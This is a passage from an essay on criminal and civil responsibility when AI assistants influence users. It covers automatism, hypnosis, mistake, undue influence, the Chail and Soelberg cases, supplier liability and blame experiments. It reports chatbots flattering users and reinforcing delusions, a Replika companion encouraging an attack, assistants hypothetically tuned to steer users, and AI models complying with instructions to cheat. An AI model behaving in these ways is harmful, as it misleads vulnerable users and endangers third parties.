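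Some writers would go further to help people like Ms Q. Grant argues that courts should extend automatism to acts inherently associated with addiction, because doctors and the US Supreme Court have recognised addiction as a disease. If a craving can make an act involuntary, an urge caused by an implant might too. But the Law Commission points out that it is difficult to tell someone who could not control herself from someone who could have but did not.

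Brain scans may not settle whether an act was voluntary. McAuley, in *Actus Reus and the Brain*, argues that neuroscientists have misunderstood the guilty act by treating its voluntary part as a process that originates in the brain. Even if engineers could show that Ms Q's urge began in the implant, a court would still have to decide whether she controlled the steering wheel. Scientific American suggests that she might remain liable but receive a lighter punishment. Cabrera and Carter-Johnson (2021), in *Emergent Neurotechnologies and Challenges to Responsibility Frameworks*, also ask when doctors and manufacturers should be liable, which may matter more to the people at the bus stop than whether Ms Q goes to prison.

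Someone persuaded by an assistant has a much weaker claim that she acted involuntarily. Maya was awake when she sent the letter and moved the shop's money, and she did both by her own effort. Whether the assistant offered both sides, flattered her or had been tuned by its supplier makes no difference to that claim. She may have other answers to a criminal charge, such as an honest mistake, but they concern what she believed and intended.

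Relying heavily on an assistant does not make an act involuntary. Ligthart, Kooijmans and colleagues warn in *Closed-Loop Brain Devices in Offender Rehabilitation* that a patient who relies too much on an implant's information may in practice leave her decisions to the device. That could reduce her autonomy, but she still acts voluntarily if she moves her own hand to carry out its advice.

An assistant's output could cause automatism only in unusual circumstances. If a flashing image it displayed gave a user an epileptic seizure, for example, her movements during the seizure would be involuntary. But the flashing light would have caused them, not anything the assistant persuaded her to believe.

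An assistant that acts for the user raises the opposite problem, because something happens without her moving at that moment. Lawyers have begun to discuss this problem for brain-computer interfaces, which let people operate a computer by imagining something. Steinert (2018) argues that the law should count some of the resulting events as actions, although they involve no bodily movement. *Committing Crimes with BCIs* (2021) also argues that such users can be criminally responsible. The case of someone who tells an assistant to send a threatening letter is easier, because typing the instruction is a voluntary act.

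### Could persuasion count as hypnosis?

The treatment of hypnosis is the best basis in existing law for arguing that an AI assistant made someone's act involuntary. The *Model Penal Code* lists hypnosis separately from sleep and unconsciousness, so someone can be awake, respond to words and still not act voluntarily. Some states, including Hawaii, have adopted this rule. The official commentary in the Hawaii State Legislature's *HRS 0702 0201* excludes hypnotic conduct from voluntary action.

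The Code's drafters believed that a hypnotised person was too dependent and helpless to be held liable. Hoctor (2009), in *The Influence of Hypnosis on Criminal Liability*, explains that only one side of a long dispute among psychologists supports this view. Some think hypnosis produces an altered state, such as a trance, in which people lose control of what they do. Others think hypnotised people play a role and choose to go along with the hypnotist. The Code's commentary drew heavily on psychoanalytic writing from the 1940s to the 1960s, but most modern theorists doubt that hypnosis can force someone to commit a crime.

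Experiments cannot easily resolve the dispute, because researchers are not allowed to make people commit real crimes. If a volunteer attacks someone with what looks like a knife, she may assume the researchers have made it safe. Hoctor found that several American courts had accepted in principle that hypnosis could support a defence of automatism, but that the defence had yet to succeed.

A Canadian case gives the comparison with assistants some support. In *Horvath v. The Queen* (1979), the Supreme Court excluded the confession of a suspect whom a police officer had inadvertently hypnotised during questioning. Conversation alone had apparently put him into what the court called a "dreamy state of altered consciousness". An assistant might conceivably do the same to a vulnerable user over a long night of conversation. But the court was deciding whether to admit a confession, not whether to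 excuse a crime, and it relied on the change in the suspect's consciousness, not on how convincing he found the officer.

A lawyer might argue that months of one-sided conversation amount to hypnosis even without a trance, but a false belief instilled this way would not make an act involuntary. Hoctor mentions a theory that a hypnotist could lead an ordinary person to violence by convincing her that a stranger was endangering her child. She would still know that she was attacking him. Psychologists who think such manipulation is possible say it would take a long time and complete control of her surroundings. An assistant may have the time, but it seldom controls what else a user sees and hears.

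A useful test from the legal scholar Paul Robinson is whether hypnosis made someone do what she would not have done after a similar suggestion while fully awake. For assistants, we could ask whether the user would have resisted the same words from a person. In Cheng and colleagues' study of flattery, telling participants that a human had written a reply did not significantly change its effects. This suggests that the replies worked through ordinary persuasion rather than a special power over the will.

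Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In the experiments on misleading AI advice, people relied on the AI less when researchers paid them to be accurate. People who adjust to a small payment can presumably adjust to the threat of punishment too, and the law excuses convulsions mainly because threats cannot affect them. A broader rule would also be hard to limit. Hoctor notes that writers have compared hypnosis with advertising, television and propaganda, and nobody thinks a shoplifter should be acquitted because an advertisement made her want what she stole.

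Even genuine hypnosis might not excuse someone who had agreed to it knowing the risk. The hypnotist could be liable for using her as an innocent instrument. When an AI assistant influences a user, there may be no one in the hypnotist's role, since developers can produce a flattering system without wanting any user to commit a crime.

### Is a test of total loss too strict?

Critics of the English test say control comes in degrees. A driver in a stupor may follow the curve of a road but be unable to react to a parked car. If a court convicts him because he could still steer, it punishes him for failing to do what he could not do. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that responsibility for failures to act should depend on what the person was capable of at the time. His argument is persuasive if the driver had no warning, but most drivers who fall into such a state had a chance to stop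 and rest.

Yeo (2001), in *Putting Voluntariness Back into Automatism*, argues that courts have confused involuntariness with unconsciousness, and would define involuntariness as a total inability to control one's actions. This test would still be strict, but it could help a fully conscious person whose implant gave her an irresistible urge. Claydon, in *Reforming Automatism and Insanity*, tests proposed reforms against an American medical report that linked a man's criminal behaviour to a brain tumour. His case raises much the same question as Ms Q's.

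Reformers have not agreed to accept partial loss of control as enough. The Law Commission's provisional proposals of 2013, as ObiterJ (2013) summarised them, would still have required that the accused "wholly lacked the capacity to control" his or her conduct. The Commission did not take them further. In *The defence of insanity*, its page about a planned new project, the Commission calls the case law incoherent and says it will begin work as resources allow.

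There is good reason to be cautious about acquitting people for reduced self-control. Anger, tiredness and drink all reduce it, and a full acquittal leaves a court with few powers to protect other people. A partial defence or a lighter sentence would suit many of these cases better, because a judge could take account of reduced control without treating it as a total loss of control.

A more generous test would do little for people whom an assistant has misled. It might excuse Ms Q if she really could not stop her hands from turning the wheel. But Maya could have stopped at any moment, and would have if she had known her partner was honest.

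## How does the law treat people who act willingly under another's influence?

Maya controlled her own movements when she accused her business partner and moved the shop's money, so she cannot rely on automatism, but other legal rules might help her. Criminal courts make far more allowance for a false belief than for a desire that somebody else created. Maya's mistake about the facts could therefore save her from a theft conviction, but a desire created by the AI assistant probably would not. Whether the assistant's supplier must pay for the harm is a separate question, and most court cases about chatbots concern suppliers.

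### A drugged intent

Barry Kingston stood trial in 1992 for indecently assaulting a 15-year-old boy. He said his co-defendant had secretly drugged him in order to photograph him with the boy and blackmail him, and he remembered nothing of the assault. According to Tan (1993), in *Law Report*, Kingston admitted to paedophile tendencies. He argued in his defence that he would not have acted on them without the drug. The judge told the jurors that "a drugged intent is still an intent", and they convicted him by ten votes to two.

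The European Commission of Human Rights' *Kingston v. the United Kingdom* (1997) recounts the appeals. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 1993. It reasoned that if a secretly administered drug makes someone lose self-control and form an intention he would not otherwise have formed, the law should excuse him because the fault is not his. The House of Lords unanimously rejected this reasoning in 1994, and the conviction stood.

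Lord Mustill said that a crime consists of a prohibited act and whatever state of mind the definition of the offence requires. Kingston's offence required an intention, and the jury had found that he had one. Whether he was morally to blame for having it could affect his punishment but not his guilt. Lord Mustill found only two old sources that supported a defence, a judge's remark from 1835 and a passage in an eighteenth-century treatise, and neither was enough. He also declined to create a new defence, partly because juries would have to work out how a particular drug had affected a particular person's self-restraint. A judge could consider that more easily when sentencing.

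The main objection is that this rule allows courts to convict someone who did nothing wrong before he lost his self-restraint. Unlike a driver who ignores his drowsiness when he could stop, a man whose coffee has been drugged has no chance to prevent that loss. Even with a lighter sentence, he would still have a conviction for a sexual offence.

Philosophical theories of manipulation do not help Kingston much. Mele's test excuses people only if their old values would have kept them from even wanting to do such a thing, and Kingston already had the desire. But Lord Mustill's reasoning would also require convicting Sally, the kind woman who killed her neighbour after psychologists replaced her values overnight. Kingston's conviction is therefore easier to defend than the rule used to justify it.

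Australia's federal criminal code takes the opposite approach and excuses conduct that results from intoxication the accused did not bring on himself. In *8.5 Involuntary intoxication*, a guide for lawyers, the Attorney-General's Department says that the accused will almost certainly need expert evidence. He also puts his own character in question by implying that the act was unlike him. The guide's example is Walsh, a young Queensland man who drank from a glass that may have contained a hallucinogen and then stabbed a neighbour who had known him since childhood. A court acquitted him under a stricter state law because he could not control himself or understand that he was doing wrong.

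Even the Australian defence would not cover someone influenced by an AI assistant, because conversation is not intoxication. Extending it would be difficult because no test could show how much of Maya's resolve came from the assistant, whereas a laboratory can detect a drug, and the drug wears off. If causing the conduct only meant contributing to it substantially, as the guide suggests it might, many offenders could also use the extended defence on the grounds that their friends influenced them.

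### Maya's mistake

In English law, theft means dishonestly taking property that belongs to someone else, intending to deprive them of it permanently. People can steal from a business they partly own, so Maya's share in the shop does not protect her, though her beliefs might.

A court would first ask what Maya actually believed about the facts. It would then ask whether ordinary decent people would consider her conduct dishonest, given that belief. The belief does not have to be reasonable, but a jury may doubt that a very unreasonable one was sincere. Maya thought she was protecting the shop's money from a thief. If she also meant to keep it for the business, she did not intend to deprive her partner of it permanently. A prosecution for theft would probably fail, even though she moved the money voluntarily.

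This would be true in all three variants of Maya's case, because a false belief can defeat a charge of theft wherever it came from. Her conversations with the assistant would help show that she was sincere. They would also show that she left out her partner's explanations, and a prosecutor might argue that she did not want to know the truth. If she had spent the money on a holiday, her belief that he was a thief would not help her much.

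A mistaken belief about the facts usually excuses someone only if the act would have been lawful had the belief been true. In November 2026 a man from Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI over an alleged plot by his estranged wife to poison him. According to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*, he alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her delusions that he was abusive and would leave her with nothing if they divorced, and then made a plan for killing him. B93.9's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) mentions a police investigation. A woman who sincerely believed these things about her husband would still have no right to poison him, because they would not justify it even if they were true.

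Self-defence is different, because a belief about an attack can justify force. In England, someone who honestly but wrongly thinks he is under attack may use as much force as would be reasonable if he were right. Many American states also require the belief itself to be reasonable. A jury there might have to decide whether it was reasonable to trust an AI assistant that said a neighbour was dangerous. The assistant's usual accuracy might count in the user's favour, but not if its warning was based only on what he had told it about the neighbour.

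Even if Maya made an honest mistake, her partner could still ask a civil court to make her return the money. He might also sue for defamation if she had shown the accusation to anyone else.

### Threats and misplaced trust

Duress can excuse people who commit a crime because someone threatens to kill or seriously injure them or a person close to them. In England, the defence applies only if a person of reasonable firmness would have given in to the threat and the accused had no safe way to avoid it. It is not available for murder. Flattery contains no threat, so it does not amount to duress. A warning that Maya would lose her shop would not be enough either, because fear of financial ruin does not count.

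AI could still be involved in duress. A criminal might use a cloned voice to convince a mother that he has kidnapped her son, then order her to carry a package of drugs. She might have a defence even though her son is safe at school, but only because she reasonably believed the threat was real.

Undue influence covers gentler pressure. It allows a court to cancel a contract, gift or will, but it doesn't excuse a crime. In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), an English case, a woman had joined a religious sisterhood and given it most of her property. The court thought the sisterhood's head had influenced her strongly enough to justify undoing the gifts, but she had waited too long to ask for them back. Courts can presume undue influence when one person trusted another and then made a transaction that needs explaining. The trusted party must then show that the other person decided freely, for example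 because they had independent advice.

Some users may trust an AI assistant in much the same way. In *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI* (Frances, Pierre and Simpson, 2026), the forensic psychiatrist Joe Simpson doubts that a claim of undue influence would succeed against a chatbot, because the party exerting the influence must benefit from the decision and it is hard to see how a chatbot would. His objection is good in the variant where the assistant flattered Maya without anyone intending it to, but weaker if the supplier tuned the assistant to earn a fee on her new account. Maya might then ask a court to cancel the account agreement and return the fee, although it is uncertain whether the court would treat her trust in the assistant as trust in its supplier.

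English courts set aside a will for undue influence only if the influence amounted to coercion, and persuasion is not enough. They can also reject a will if someone turned the person making it against a relative by making false claims about that relative, either knowing the claims were false or not caring whether they were true. Suppose a widower disinherits his daughter after an AI assistant repeatedly agrees with his false belief that she only wants his money. Nobody has coerced him, and perhaps nobody has lied to him. His daughter might have no claim on either ground, even though the false belief decided who inherited his house.

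### Mental illness and mitigation

Being misled by an AI assistant does not make a sane person legally insane, but someone who develops psychosis while using one might meet the legal test if the illness keeps him from understanding what he is doing or that it is wrong.

Samuel Whittemore killed his wife and attacked his mother in Maine in February 2025. He thought robots were taking over the world, the Bangor Daily News (2025) reported. In October 2025 a judge found him not criminally responsible, and the state sent him to a psychiatric hospital. Forensic psychologists had testified that he had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1491*. He used ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day, but according to the database, reports have not established that it told him to be violent. His defence was based on his illness, regardless of whether the chatbot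 had made it worse.

An English court has sentenced a man whom a chatbot encouraged. On Christmas Day 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail, then 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow and told a police officer that he was there to kill the Queen. *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (Hilliard, 2023) describes Chail's conversations with Sarai, a companion he had created on the app Replika. He told Sarai that he was an assassin and believed his purpose was to kill the Queen. Three days before the attack, he wondered about bringing it forward, and Sarai told him that would be fine.

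Chail did not get the idea of killing the Queen from Sarai, his Replika chatbot. He joined Replika on 2 December, more than three weeks after buying the crossbow, and the judge found that he had first thought of killing her earlier that year. Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live. The judge accepted Chail's account that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up. The chatbot therefore seems to have both encouraged the attack and helped to stop it.

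Three psychiatrists disagreed about how much Chail was to blame. One thought his mental disorders had critically impaired his judgement and self-control. Another thought they had impaired him to some extent, and that loneliness and depression had made him especially vulnerable to the chatbot's encouragement. The prosecution's expert accepted that the chatbot might have strengthened his intentions, but did not think he was psychotic or less responsible. Hilliard concluded that Chail had become psychotic by the day of the attack, but that his responsibility was still significant because he had formed the plan while he was well.

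Chail had pleaded guilty to three offences. The table shows how the judge calculated each sentence, in months.

| Offence | Before allowing for mental disorder | After allowing for mental disorder | After credit for pleading guilty | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempting to injure or alarm the Sovereign | 80 | 66 | 44 | 44 |
| Having an offensive weapon | 42 | 35 | 23 | 16 |
| Making threats to kill | 96 | 80 | 53 | 48 |

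As the last step, the judge kept the total proportionate by setting it at nine years. He added five years of supervision after release and ordered that Chail stay in a secure hospital until he was well enough for prison. The judge had reduced each sentence by about a sixth for mental disorder but made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. He treated Chail's belief that he could reach a real being through the app as a symptom of psychosis.

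Neither Chail nor Whittemore persuaded a court that an AI system's influence was a defence in itself. A judge might still give a lighter sentence to a mentally healthy user. England's sentencing guidelines for theft already treat people as less culpable if others drew them into the crime by coercion, intimidation or exploitation. A supplier that secretly tuned an assistant might count as exploiting its users, but an assistant that merely agreed with them probably would not.

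Chat records can also hurt a defendant, since a user who ignores an assistant's objections can hardly claim that it encouraged him. At the 2026 trial over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, jurors heard that the accused had repeatedly asked ChatGPT for pictures of a burning city. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Pushed Back on LA Fire Suspect's Vision of Burning City* (2026) reported that he swore at it when it told him the scene was too violent.

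Courts have faced a similar problem with Parkinson's drugs that cause compulsive urges. In 2011 a Tasmanian court convicted a former politician of sexual offences against a child, but suspended his prison sentence after hearing evidence that his medication had contributed to the offences. In 2012 a French appeal court ordered the drug company GlaxoSmithKline to compensate a patient who had become a compulsive gambler. A drug can therefore reduce a patient's punishment without excusing him, and its maker can also be liable.

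### Can a supplier be liable for what a user chose to do?

Courts can hold one person liable for contributing to a harm without reducing the blame of the person who caused it directly. In many American states, a bar that keeps serving a drunk customer may have to compensate the people he injures while driving home, and he can still go to prison for driving drunk. An AI supplier could similarly be liable for encouraging a crime that the user committed willingly.

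Lawyers are now testing this after the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother, Suzanne Adams, in Connecticut in August 2025. Soelberg, who was 56 and had a history of mental instability, apparently killed her and then himself. For months he had told ChatGPT that people, including his mother, were spying on him and plotting to kill him. Adams's estate alleges that ChatGPT affirmed and intensified these delusions (A&E Crime + Investigation, *Can AI Companies Be Held Liable for Crimes Their Users Commit?*, 2026). According to the complaint quoted by Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), Adams never used ChatGPT and did not know what it was telling her son.

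Soelberg's own estate is also suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT caused his death too. OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss or pause this suit because his mother's estate already had one in California state court. The judge refused in April 2026, as Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* reported. He said ChatGPT might have encouraged violence against others without encouraging self-harm, or the reverse, and that OpenAI might have known of one risk but not the other. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

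In February 2026, a California court coordinated the Adams case with eleven others. The plaintiffs say that ChatGPT's "sycophantic design" reinforced delusions and suicidal thoughts, according to the National Law Review.

Their claims rest mainly on product liability and negligence. Under strict product liability, a plaintiff must prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Ayanian points out in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have usually treated software as a service instead of a product. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* went ahead in Florida despite this. The case was brought by the mother of Sewell Setzer III, who died by suicide at 14 after using Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters.

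In May 2025 the judge in *Garcia* allowed most of the mother's claims to go ahead. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the judge treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. Character.AI and Google, which had invested in Character.AI, settled this suit and four other families' suits in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death.

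A company can be sued for negligence even if what it offers is not legally a product. A California judge decided that social media platforms were not products but let negligence claims continue. The plaintiff must show that the company owed a duty of care, broke it and caused harm. The duty may depend on what the company knew. OpenAI has asked a Florida court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That argument would be weaker if the company had noticed the danger. In another suit, families allege that ChatGPT flagged a potential threat before a mass shooting but that OpenAI did not alert the authorities (Daily Journal's *OpenAI sued over alleged failure to prevent mass shooting* (2026)).

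Criminal liability for a supplier is much less likely. In *Commonwealth v. Carter*, a Massachusetts court convicted a young woman of involuntary manslaughter in 2017 because she had told a friend to go back to a suicide attempt he had abandoned. The state's highest court upheld the conviction. Under that ruling, words can legally cause a death even when the listener acts on them himself. But Carter knew the danger her friend was in at that moment and chose what to say to him, whereas an AI company's staff may know only that some users are at risk. Law professor Eugene Volokh told A&E Crime + Investigation that he could imagine a prosecution for gross negligence or recklessness, but thought most prosecutors would be reluctant to bring one.

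### Causation and free speech

In California negligence cases, plaintiffs must prove that the chatbot was a substantial factor in the harm, but not that it was the only cause. Soelberg's mental instability therefore does not defeat the claims, but OpenAI could argue that he would have killed his mother anyway. Chail's case shows how strong such an argument can be, since he already had a plan and a crossbow when he started using a chatbot.

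Companies can also argue that heavy chatbot use was a symptom of a user's illness, not its cause. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic and convinced that he could predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs. ChatGPT consistently reinforced these beliefs. Seven months after leaving hospital, the man had no symptoms and was working full time.

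Østergaard takes the case as support for the view that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But a first episode of mania often comes in early adulthood, and manic people may talk and work obsessively. We cannot tell from a single case whether the man would have become ill without ChatGPT. The case is better evidence that ChatGPT shaped his beliefs once he was becoming ill, which might matter more to a court if someone had acted violently on those beliefs.

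The other main dispute is whether the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output, as Character Technologies argued in *Garcia*. The judge was not prepared to treat the output as speech at that early stage, and the case settled before the question was decided. By October 2026 the issue had come up again in Florida, where a widow suing over the university shooting argued that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI (Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

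Another possible defense is Section 230, a 1996 American law that protects online companies from liability for what their users post. The law professor Mary Anne Franks told A&E Crime + Investigation that the law should clearly not apply to generative AI, but that the courts had not settled the question. A chatbot's supplier has a weaker claim to this protection than a forum's owner, because the supplier's own system writes the replies.

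Courts have tried to avoid the free speech problem by separating a chatbot's design from its content. This distinction works well for problems such as a missing age check or a failure to end a dangerous conversation, but it is harder to apply to flattery. Maya could call the assistant's habit of agreeing with her a design defect, but the habit harmed her only through what the assistant said, such as that her partner was a thief. A court that allowed her claim would have to explain why it was not simply punishing the supplier for an opinion.

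Maya's partner would face a more basic obstacle, because he suffered no physical injury. Mondaq describes a New York case in which a federal court dismissed product liability claims over online gambling addiction for this reason. Consumer protection law, which covers deceptive business practices, may be more useful. Kentucky used it to sue Character Technologies in January 2026. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October 2026, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that many of their accusations resembled earlier ones against Meta. If the supplier had presented a secretly tuned assistant as impartial, Maya might recover her losses under such a law. Her partner would probably have to sue Maya, because he had bought nothing from the supplier.

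## Does following AI advice reduce the blame a person receives?

If Maya's business partner sued her over the false accusation, she might answer that an AI assistant had told her he was a thief. Her answer raises the questions of whether people feel less responsible when they act on AI advice, whether others blame them less, and whether others should. In one experiment that directly tested whether others assign less blame, bad advice from an AI reduced punishment by about a fifth, the same as bad advice from a person. Advice ought to reduce blame only if it changed what someone had good reason to believe or was able to do. The AI's supplier may also be at fault, but that does not by itself excuse the user.

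### Do people feel less responsible?

People feel less responsible when a machine leaves them nothing to decide. Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026), in *Don't blame me*, asked 274 people to oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. In each one, participants saw six possible actions and had seven seconds to choose one or reject them all. Depending on the group, an AI system left six, four, two or one of the actions available and blocked the rest. The last emergency always ended in a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure.

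Participants with one permitted action felt less responsible for the crash than the others, and felt they had contributed less to it and understood less about it. But those with two actions felt about as responsible as those with six, so even a narrow choice was enough to make people feel more responsible. The number of actions did not affect how responsible participants held the developer. According to the paper's abstract, it did not affect how responsible they held the AI either, although the detailed results show a small difference between the groups with one action and six.

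These results give no reason to expect an AI assistant's user to feel less responsible, because she nearly always has more than one option. She might even feel more responsible than if she had worked with a person. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with about 1,800 people, about a two-member bank team that had made a harmful mistake with loans. Some participants imagined that they were on the team. In the first experiment, they took 48 out of 100 points of responsibility when their teammate was an AI system and 41 when it was a human colleague. In later experiments the gap was about ten points.

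Nobody in these experiments had really harmed a customer. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their predictions in advance. Participants also had to divide a fixed 100 points, so anyone who thought it silly to hold software responsible had to give the person more. The experiments compared two kinds of teammate, so they do not show whether people feel less responsible with an AI's help than when they work alone.

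What people will ask a machine to do is indirect evidence of how responsible they feel. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which gave them a reason to lie. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. About 75% were honest when they told a machine exactly which number to report for each roll, and about 50% were when they chose example data to train it. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", about 15% chose full accuracy.

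Köbis and colleagues explain this by saying that vague instructions help people avoid the discomfort of seeing themselves as dishonest. The comparison is rough because any setting short of full accuracy counted as cheating, and turning a dial slightly may not be as bad as reporting a false number. The vagueness of the instruction seems to have mattered more than whether it went to a machine. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter of the instructions asked for cheating, and the researchers found no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more often than they asked human agents.

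When told to cheat fully, about half of the human agents refused, even though they would have earned more by obeying. The AI models overwhelmingly complied. Someone who delegates a dishonest task to a machine may therefore feel no less responsible than if she had given it to an employee, but the machine is less likely to refuse.

### Do other people blame them less?

The best evidence on blame comes from an experiment in which people had to pay to punish others. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while the rest went to a carbon-offset scheme. Some had first read advice, written by a person or by OpenAI's GPT-4, that recommended one of the two options. Another 633 people, representative of the US population, then judged these choices. They could spend up to 20 points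 of their own money to punish each choice, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker.

On average, the judges spent 5.4 points on punishing a selfish choice made without advice, 4.3 points if the decision-maker had followed selfish advice, and 6.1 if she had ignored advice to be generous. Selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, with almost no difference between advice written by a person and advice written by GPT-4. When the judges divided 100 points of responsibility for a selfish choice between the decision-maker and the adviser, they gave 38 to a human adviser and 36 to GPT-4.

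Maya's situation differs from this experiment, in which the decision-makers knew exactly what each option would do, so the advice could tempt them but not mislead them. They also hadn't asked for it. A user who keeps rephrasing her question until an assistant approves of what she already wants to do has a weaker excuse than someone who received bad advice unprompted.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) swapped the roles of a person and an AI system in matched stories about hacking bank accounts. Participants rated each party's blame on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

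| Story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person orders the hacking and the AI does it | 87 | 47 |
| The AI orders the hacking and the person does it | 87 | 57 |
| The person asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 |
| The AI asks for money and the person decides to hack | 94 | 26 |

The person who obeyed an AI's order to commit a crime received as much blame as the person who gave such an order. When only one of the two had chosen the crime, participants put most of the blame on that one, even if it was the AI. No story had one person giving orders to another, so we cannot tell whether "the AI told me to" is a worse excuse than "my boss told me to". Nyilasy and colleagues' results suggest that blaming the AI might be slightly worse, since outsiders judging the bank team gave an employee about 65 points when the teammate was an AI and between 51 and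 54 when it was another employee.

### Doctors who follow or reject AI advice

Ignoring correct advice can also increase the blame a person receives for a mistake. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged malpractice cases. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. Just over 56% sided with the patient when the case did not mention AI. Half did so when an AI system had also missed the bleeding, and nearly three-quarters did so when the AI had found it.

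Jurors became more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong. When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding and jurors knew what proportion of the AI's all-clears were mistaken, a third sided with the patient. The lead researcher, Michael Bernstein, thinks people otherwise tend to assume AI gets everything right.

Following AI advice can also protect a doctor. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on 2,000 American adults. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 Germans and 248 German doctors. In the scenario, a patient with ovarian cancer was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's advice on her chemotherapy dose. Participants rated how reasonable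 the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, the Americans rated accepting the advice as more reasonable (5.45) than rejecting it (4.74). When it recommended an unusual dose, their ratings for accepting (5.16) and rejecting (5.03) did not differ meaningfully. The German groups showed the same pattern. AI advice also gave doctors some protection when they departed from normal practice. Americans thought it more reasonable to give an unusual dose on the AI's advice (5.16) than against it (4.74). The German doctors agreed, but the German public saw little difference.

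These judgements encourage doctors to agree with AI even when they have good reason not to. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the researcher Grayson Baird warns that radiologists who fear being wrong after disagreeing with AI will order more follow-up tests, and that patients bear the anxiety and the cost. Jurors also judge a decision after learning how it turned out, so if a radiologist rejects ten false alarms and one true one, the court will hear only about the true one.

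### Credit for good results

Some philosophers argue that AI help reduces credit for good results more than it reduces blame for bad ones. People earn credit by contributing skill or effort, but they can be blamed just for being careless. If a man reads out a eulogy that an AI assistant wrote and it moves the mourners, he deserves little admiration for the writing. But he is still to blame if it gets the widow's name wrong, because he should have read it through first.

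This argument is convincing for achievements that take skill, but less so for moral choices. A woman who gives her bonus to a food bank at an assistant's suggestion still gives up her own money. Leib and colleagues found no sign of an asymmetry for choices of this kind. When people followed GPT-4's advice, judges assigned GPT-4 35 points of responsibility for a generous choice and 36 for a selfish one. Their experiment measured punishment and responsibility but not praise, and choosing the generous option took no skill, so it does not test the argument about eulogies.

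Users can also earn credit for how they use an AI assistant. A student who spots a flaw in the assistant's proof has done something difficult, even if she could not have written the rest of the proof.

### Is anyone responsible when nobody was in control?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn create a responsibility gap, because "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to be responsible for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). The manufacturer cannot predict what the machine will learn, and the owner cannot predict what it will do. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) reports that Robert Sparrow extended the argument to autonomous weapons. It also describes a later split between fatalists, who think nothing can close the gap, and deflationists, who think existing institutions can cope.

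Others deny there is a responsibility gap. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, rejects both the pessimists who want to stop building such systems and the optimists who want to bridge the gap, because both assume it exists. Kiener (2025) argues instead for "responsibility abundance", in which many people are responsible for the harm an AI system causes.

Matthias's argument applies less well to advice than to machines that act alone, because a person decides whether to follow the advice. Maya, for example, knew what her letter said when she sent it. But there might still be nobody to blame if a user hurt someone by following flattering advice, when she had no reason to suspect flattery and the developers had taken every reasonable precaution against it.

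Harm involving AI for which no one is to blame would be sad, but not a new kind of problem. If a driver brakes in time and her car slides on invisible ice, we call it an accident and don't look for a culprit. We may still want someone to put things right. *The Accountability Horizon* mentions a proposal by Goetze that people can take responsibility vicariously for harm they are closely tied to, much as a father might pay for a window his daughter broke. Developers could do the same without admitting carelessness.

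### The moral crumple zone

A more common injustice may be that someone is blamed for a system she barely controlled. Elish (2019) named this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones*, after studying several well-known accidents with automated systems and their press coverage. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, summarises Elish's point as the nearest human operator protecting the technology by absorbing the blame.

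The drone experiment shows how easily a designer could create such a zone. Participants with one permitted action could reject it, but that would not have saved the drone. Across all groups, people rejected every action in fewer than 2% of decisions. Blocking options improved decisions only when a single one remained, and at that point the person contributed almost nothing to the decision but could still be blamed for it.

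Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, offer a way to measure how much a person contributes. They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and define her share as

H(X|Y) / H(X)

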